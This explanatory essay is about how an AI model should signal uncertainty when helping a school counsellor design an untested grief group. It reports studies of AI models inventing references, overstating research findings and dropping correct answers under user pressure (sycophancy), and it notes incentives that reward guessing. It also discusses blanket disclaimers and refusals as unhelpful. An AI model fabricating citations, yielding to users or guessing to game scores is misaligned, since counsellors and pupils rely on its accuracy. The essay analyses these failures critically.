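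These were quiz questions with known answers. Nobody can look up the effect of the grief group, so if an assistant called it "70% likely to help", the number would have no basis. It is more honest to describe the evidence, for example by saying that no study has tested the whole programme and that a similar skills course had disappointing results.

### Why a general disclaimer doesn't help

The typical disclaimer that an answer is no substitute for professional advice doesn't suit co-design, where the user is the professional. It also addresses none of the four questions.

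It is also the same for every request. A reader who sees a disclaimer should update their view of a draft like this:

odds that the draft is unsafe, after reading = odds before × (chance of a disclaimer on an unsafe draft ÷ chance of one on a safe draft)

If an assistant adds the disclaimer to everything, a translated breathing exercise will carry the same warning as three weeks of retelling. The disclaimer is then certain to appear whether or not a design warrants particular doubt, so it gives the reader no evidence either way.

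Disclaimers have also become less common in some models. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to models released from 2022 to 2025. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% to 0.97%. The 26.3% comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which included a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers about mental health. Sharma and colleagues counted only statements that the model was not a medical professional or could not give medical advice. They didn't count advice to see a doctor, so the models may have remained more cautious than the figures suggest.

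In later studies, disclaimer rates vary widely by product. *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots* found disclaimers in 10% of ChatGPT's answers and 60% of Gemini's. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* tested newer models on questions about brain aneurysms. GPT-5.4 almost never included a disclaimer, while Claude Opus 4.6 included one in more than 93% of its answers. Disclaimers may be a useful reminder for the public, but a counsellor loses very little without them.

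### Invented references

Models invent references more often on less familiar topics. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write six literature reviews on mental disorders. Of its 176 references, 35 (19.9%) did not exist. The share of invented references was 6% for depression, 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder. It reached 46% in a specialised review of digital treatments for binge eating. School grief groups are probably closer in familiarity to the specialised topics than to depression in general.

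Clicking on a reference may not show that it is fake. GPT-4o gave a DOI, an identifying code, for 33 of the invented references, and 21 of those codes led to real but unrelated papers.

Newer models still invent references when they work from memory. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models without web search to supply a missing reference for passages from biomedical papers. The five models released in 2026 invented 35.3% of references and got every checked detail right in only 31.8% of responses. The task may have been harder than usual, because most of the passages originally cited a fabricated paper and there may have been no obvious real one to find.

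Web search helps, but the links can also be false. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that 3% to 13% of the links that ten systems cited had probably never existed. Claude Sonnet 4.5's links failed 17.4% of the time in health, compared with 4.0% in mathematics. When the researchers gave three models a tool for checking links, the share of dead links fell below 1%. Developers could easily adopt such a tool widely, but a working link may still lead to a study that found something other than what the assistant says it did.

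### Overstated findings

A model can cite a real study and still exaggerate its findings. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts to find those that turned a result about the people in a study into a general truth or a recommendation. One of their examples is changing "OCD patients benefit from CBT" to "CBT should be recommended for OCD patients".

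DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B stated results more broadly than the original texts did in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries of medical articles as in summaries by human experts. Some of these generalisations may have been justified, since Peters and Chin-Yee checked only whether they went further than the original. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion overall, although it seemed to help Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

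Models may overgeneralise partly because they find sweeping statements convincing. *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that models rated such statements more highly than laypeople or experts did.

Current research assistants have a similar problem. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) describe one version, "unsupported composition", that closely matches the argument from tested components. The assistant finds support for each part of a claim and then states the whole as if someone had tested it. In one example, an assistant found evidence that each of three techniques can make a language model cheaper to run, then wrote that using all three together "ensures" the benefit, although no study had tested the combination.

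On one set of research questions, 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions went materially beyond their sources, compared with 52% of Claude Opus 5.5's and 93% of Gemini Deep Research's. A language model flagged these conclusions, and a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the flags, so the true shares may be lower.

GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened only 2%. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave these models the full documents and told them to match their claims to the evidence, the share of overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Either step alone helped much less. Telling an assistant to be careful therefore seems to work best when it has the full text of the studies. None of this research was about therapies, but a counsellor could easily paste in the full text of a trial before asking what conclusions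 it supports.

### Giving way to the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) had nine models diagnose written cases. A simulated patient then insisted three times on a different, wrong diagnosis without reporting new symptoms. The models adopted the patient's diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations.

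The two newest commercial models did better, but when the wrong diagnosis was close to the right one, Claude Sonnet 5 still adopted it in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of these conversations, often to a third one that the patient hadn't mentioned. Across the models, a patient who only expressed doubt led them to change the diagnosis more often than most patients who argued for a particular disease.

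An assistant should change a warning only if the user provides new information or points out a real mistake. If it advises against group retelling but drops the warning when the counsellor replies that group retelling is standard practice, the counsellor may think the matter is settled, although the evidence hasn't changed. The trainee doctors in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* described models that sounded certain and revealed their limits only when challenged. But challenging a model doesn't reliably reveal its limits if it changes its answer whenever someone objects.

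An assistant can also defer when nobody has disagreed with it, as it did when it accepted the counsellor's request for eight sessions without question.

### How readers respond to confident and cautious wording

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that people often rely on a model's answer however the model words its confidence. When the researchers prompted models to state their confidence, an average of 47% of the confident answers were wrong. But according to *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), an earlier study found that a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to follow a wrong answer.

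The largest of these experiments found only a small effect. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American adults one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or a blood pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, including one with a starting dose five times too high. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers marked high-confidence at 3.77 and that of answers marked low-confidence at 3.62.

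The labels had much the same effect on right and wrong answers, as expected, because the researchers put both kinds of label on both kinds of answer. Readers believed the labels slightly but couldn't tell whether they were correct, so a label's usefulness depends on the assistant's own judgement.

People also disagree about what "confidence" means. In interviews for the same paper, some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, and others the share of the answer that was right. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer. A counsellor who saw "85% confident" above the grief programme could read it as a claim about the references, the design or its safety. The assistant is clearer if it says which of these is uncertain.

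Two other studies give little support to longer warnings. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people about 15 invented chatbot answers to health questions. A tentative tone made little difference, and disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people would seek a second opinion. The survey was exploratory and didn't vary tone and accuracy independently. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explaining an AI's uncertainty didn't change people's confidence in their decisions or how much they said they relied on the AI, but they were somewhat less confident when the AI was less certain.

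These participants were mostly laypeople judging answers that were either right or wrong. Practitioners deciding whether to run a programme could respond quite differently. Still, the results are a good reason to keep warnings short and to connect each one to something the practitioner can do.

### What developers ask of their models

Developers already ask for much of this in general terms. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks Claude to be calibrated, to admit uncertainty or ignorance when it matters, and to volunteer information the user would probably want. But it treats unnecessary warnings as a fault, so a disclaimer on every reply would not meet its standard.

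The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from May 2024, ranked answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. Later versions link how models express uncertainty to the stakes and tell models not to be sycophantic. The ranking is easy to apply to a reference, which either exists or doesn't, but harder to apply to the grief group, because nobody knows which answer is right. The most accurate reply an assistant can give is to say confidently that the programme is untested.

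HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in May 2025, shows how a developer can score this behaviour. It has 5,000 health conversations, and 262 doctors helped write the criteria for grading replies. Each criterion adds or subtracts up to ten points, and a reply's score is its total divided by the maximum possible. In 1,071 of the conversations, the main challenge is responding under uncertainty. HealthBench distinguishes between uncertainty that the user could reduce by giving more information and uncertainty that would remain anyway. The assistant should therefore ask what caused the pupil's death, because the user may know, and say that nobody knows what effect the new programme will have.

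Other incentives may push models the opposite way. Zhou and colleagues found that the people whose preferences developers use to train models tended to mark down texts that expressed uncertainty. In 2025 Adam Kalai and colleagues pointed out that most tests also reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a model should always guess. They proposed that a wrong answer should lose t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence required. The expected score for answering with a probability p of being right is then

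p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. If a reference should be at least 90% certain, an invented one would cost nine points. This would suit references well, but a developer can't grade forecasts about new therapies this way until someone has run the trials.

### Two replies to the counsellor

The assistant's first reply to the counsellor is the complete programme. Suppose it ended with the sentence "This programme is for information only and does not replace professional judgement."

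The second reply might read:

> Could you tell me how the pupil died, which classmates were close to them, and whether anyone was struggling before the death? Your answers would change this plan. If it may have been suicide, I'd want you to talk to a specialist before starting any group. Trauma and Grief Component Therapy for Adolescents is a tested group programme for teenagers with severe trauma or grief symptoms. It isn't meant for every classmate two weeks after a death, but it may suit pupils who are still struggling later, and a trained clinician should assess them first. For now, a plain support group is probably safer than a structured therapy. The one-page outline I suggest is a new design, and I know of no study that has tested it as a whole. It includes calming skills, but I doubt they will help, because a similar course for whole classes didn't help pupils of about 13 and may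 have made some worse. I'm uncertain about sharing in the group, which may comfort pupils but can also spread upsetting details. Sharing memories and saying goodbye is probably low risk, but I haven't checked for trials. I left out retelling the death because single sessions of this kind didn't prevent later problems in adults and may have harmed some. I suggest giving every pupil the same short distress questionnaire each week and speaking the same day to any pupil whose score jumps. If two pupils get worse and stay worse for two meetings, the group should pause and you should call a specialist. Any mention of suicide needs immediate help. If you share this outline, every page should keep the label "Untested draft", with the date, the model's name and your original request.

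This reply is a proposal. No professional body has adopted it as a standard, and nobody has tested whether counsellors who receive it run safer groups.

### Why the second reply is built this way

The questions come first because their answers could rule out the whole plan. They take a minute to answer, and the assistant can't answer them itself.

The tested programme comes before the new one because it might make the new one unnecessary. Christopher Layne and colleagues tested it in a randomised trial, published in 2008, of 127 Bosnian secondary pupils with severe symptoms some years after the war. All of them had classroom lessons on coping, and about half also had 17 sessions of group therapy. Trauma and depression symptoms fell in both groups, but grief symptoms fell significantly only in the pupils who had the therapy. Chambless and Hollon warn against comparing groups this way, so the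 evidence that the therapy added a benefit is modest, though it is more than the assistant's draft has.

The Bosnian programme includes retelling, which is evidence against the claim that group retelling is always harmful. But the programme chose pupils with severe symptoms and treated them years after the events, while the counsellor's group would take any classmate within weeks. The assistant therefore leaves retelling out and says so in its reply, because a counsellor who knows the technique from training might otherwise add it.

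The reply has a separate label for each component and for the whole design, because a single verdict would hide the difference between them. The labels are in words, since a percentage would look more precise than the evidence allows. "I haven't checked for trials" is more useful than "some evidence suggests", because the counsellor then knows what still needs checking.

The assistant gives the counsellor a one-page outline and holds back the complete programme until the counsellor has answered the questions. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made people more confident, and eight finished agendas might do the same. An outline is also easier to change. However, it leaves the counsellor more work to do before the first meeting, and some counsellors would go elsewhere for a finished version.

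The group needs the questionnaire and stopping rule because nobody can yet say whether it is harmful. The rule allows for false alarms. A change of about 6 points counts as reliable on the scale used earlier, but measurement error alone would produce a rise that large in about 2.5% of comparisons. Comparing ten pupils with their first scores at seven later meetings makes 70 comparisons, so the counsellor should expect about 1.75 false alarms, or fewer if distress is generally falling. Under the rule, the counsellor therefore talks to a pupil after a single jump and pauses the group if two pupils show a lasting rise.

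The last paragraph starts the provenance statement while the model's name and the request are still on the screen. It also warns the neighbouring school without relying on the counsellor to remember to do so.

Researchers could easily test the two replies by giving each to a random half of a few hundred counsellors and asking for the plan they would use. They could count how many plans include group retelling, how many counsellors look up the tested programme, and how many copies keep the "Untested draft" label when counsellors share them. This would show whether the wording changes what counsellors plan, but not whether pupils do better.

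### Objections

The most practical objection is that people stop reading warnings they see often. In 2006 Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of computer alerts about unsafe prescriptions and found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of the alerts. Many were irrelevant, so overriding them was often sensible. There is less evidence about AI, though *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* mentions alert fatigue among doctors who repeatedly use AI detection software.

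This is a strong argument against warning about everything, but a weaker one against the second reply, whose warnings are about one plan and come with steps the counsellor can take. Even so, the reply contains at least six cautions, and a busy counsellor might skim them. If an assistant could give only one warning, it should be that nobody has tested the programme and that group retelling could harm some pupils.

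Professionals may also find warnings patronising. An experienced bereavement therapist already knows that grief groups can go wrong, but still needs to be told where the design came from and whether the assistant checked the references, because clinical experience won't reveal either. There is a little evidence that clinicians welcome such candour. Psychologists in the study by Tan and colleagues praised ChatGPT-4 for calling its account of a client's problems a "first step" that needed further assessment. An assistant could reasonably shorten its explanations for a specialist, but it should still say that the design is new.

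A refusal could do more harm than a cautious answer, because the counsellor might copy an untested programme from a website that has no warnings. The second reply avoids this by declining only part of the request. However, a model that admits ignorance about some things may still be wrong about the rest. In the study by Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 declined to supply a reference for 52.1% of the prompts, which reduced the number of invented references. But 21.3% of the references it did supply were invented, compared with 13.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rarely declined.

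The hardest objection is that the model may fail to identify its design as new. It has no complete list of tested programmes, and a combination of familiar parts can look like an established therapy. Better search would help, but failing to find a trial doesn't prove that none exists.

An assistant that isn't sure whether a design has been tested can treat it as untested unless it has opened a study of that version. Wrongly calling a design untested is clearly the better mistake, because the counsellor then has to look for a trial that exists, whereas wrongly calling it tested may put pupils through a programme that nobody would otherwise have risked. The wording should also match what the assistant did, so "I found no study of this programme" is accurate where "no study exists" might not be.

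### Matching the warning to the risk

An assistant should give a stronger warning the more harm a plan could do and the further the plan is from anything researchers have tested. The four degrees of co-design roughly measure that distance.

| What the assistant did | Lower stakes | Higher stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Found a tested programme | Link to the programme and its main study | Also say whom the study left out |
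| Reworded it | No warning | Ask a fluent speaker to check any safety instructions |
| Adapted it | Say what changed | Also say whether a core component changed, and suggest a specialist's review and outcome measures |
| Invented something | One line saying that it is new and untested | Tested alternatives first, then component labels, named risks, outcome measures, a stopping rule and a provenance note |

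A workshop that teaches healthy adults to plan their week would usually have lower stakes, even if the assistant invented every exercise. The stakes are higher when clients are children, recently traumatised or at risk of suicide, when they can't easily leave, or when one person's distress can spread through a group. The grief group has most of these features.

Scale matters too, so a request to "make this ready to share" deserves a stronger warning than the original request did.

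The same conversation can also move from one row of the table to another. The counsellor might start by asking for a Spanish translation of a breathing exercise, which needs no warning, and then ask for a version that pupils do in pairs while describing the death. The assistant should give the warning when it answers the second request, because the paired version is a new design.
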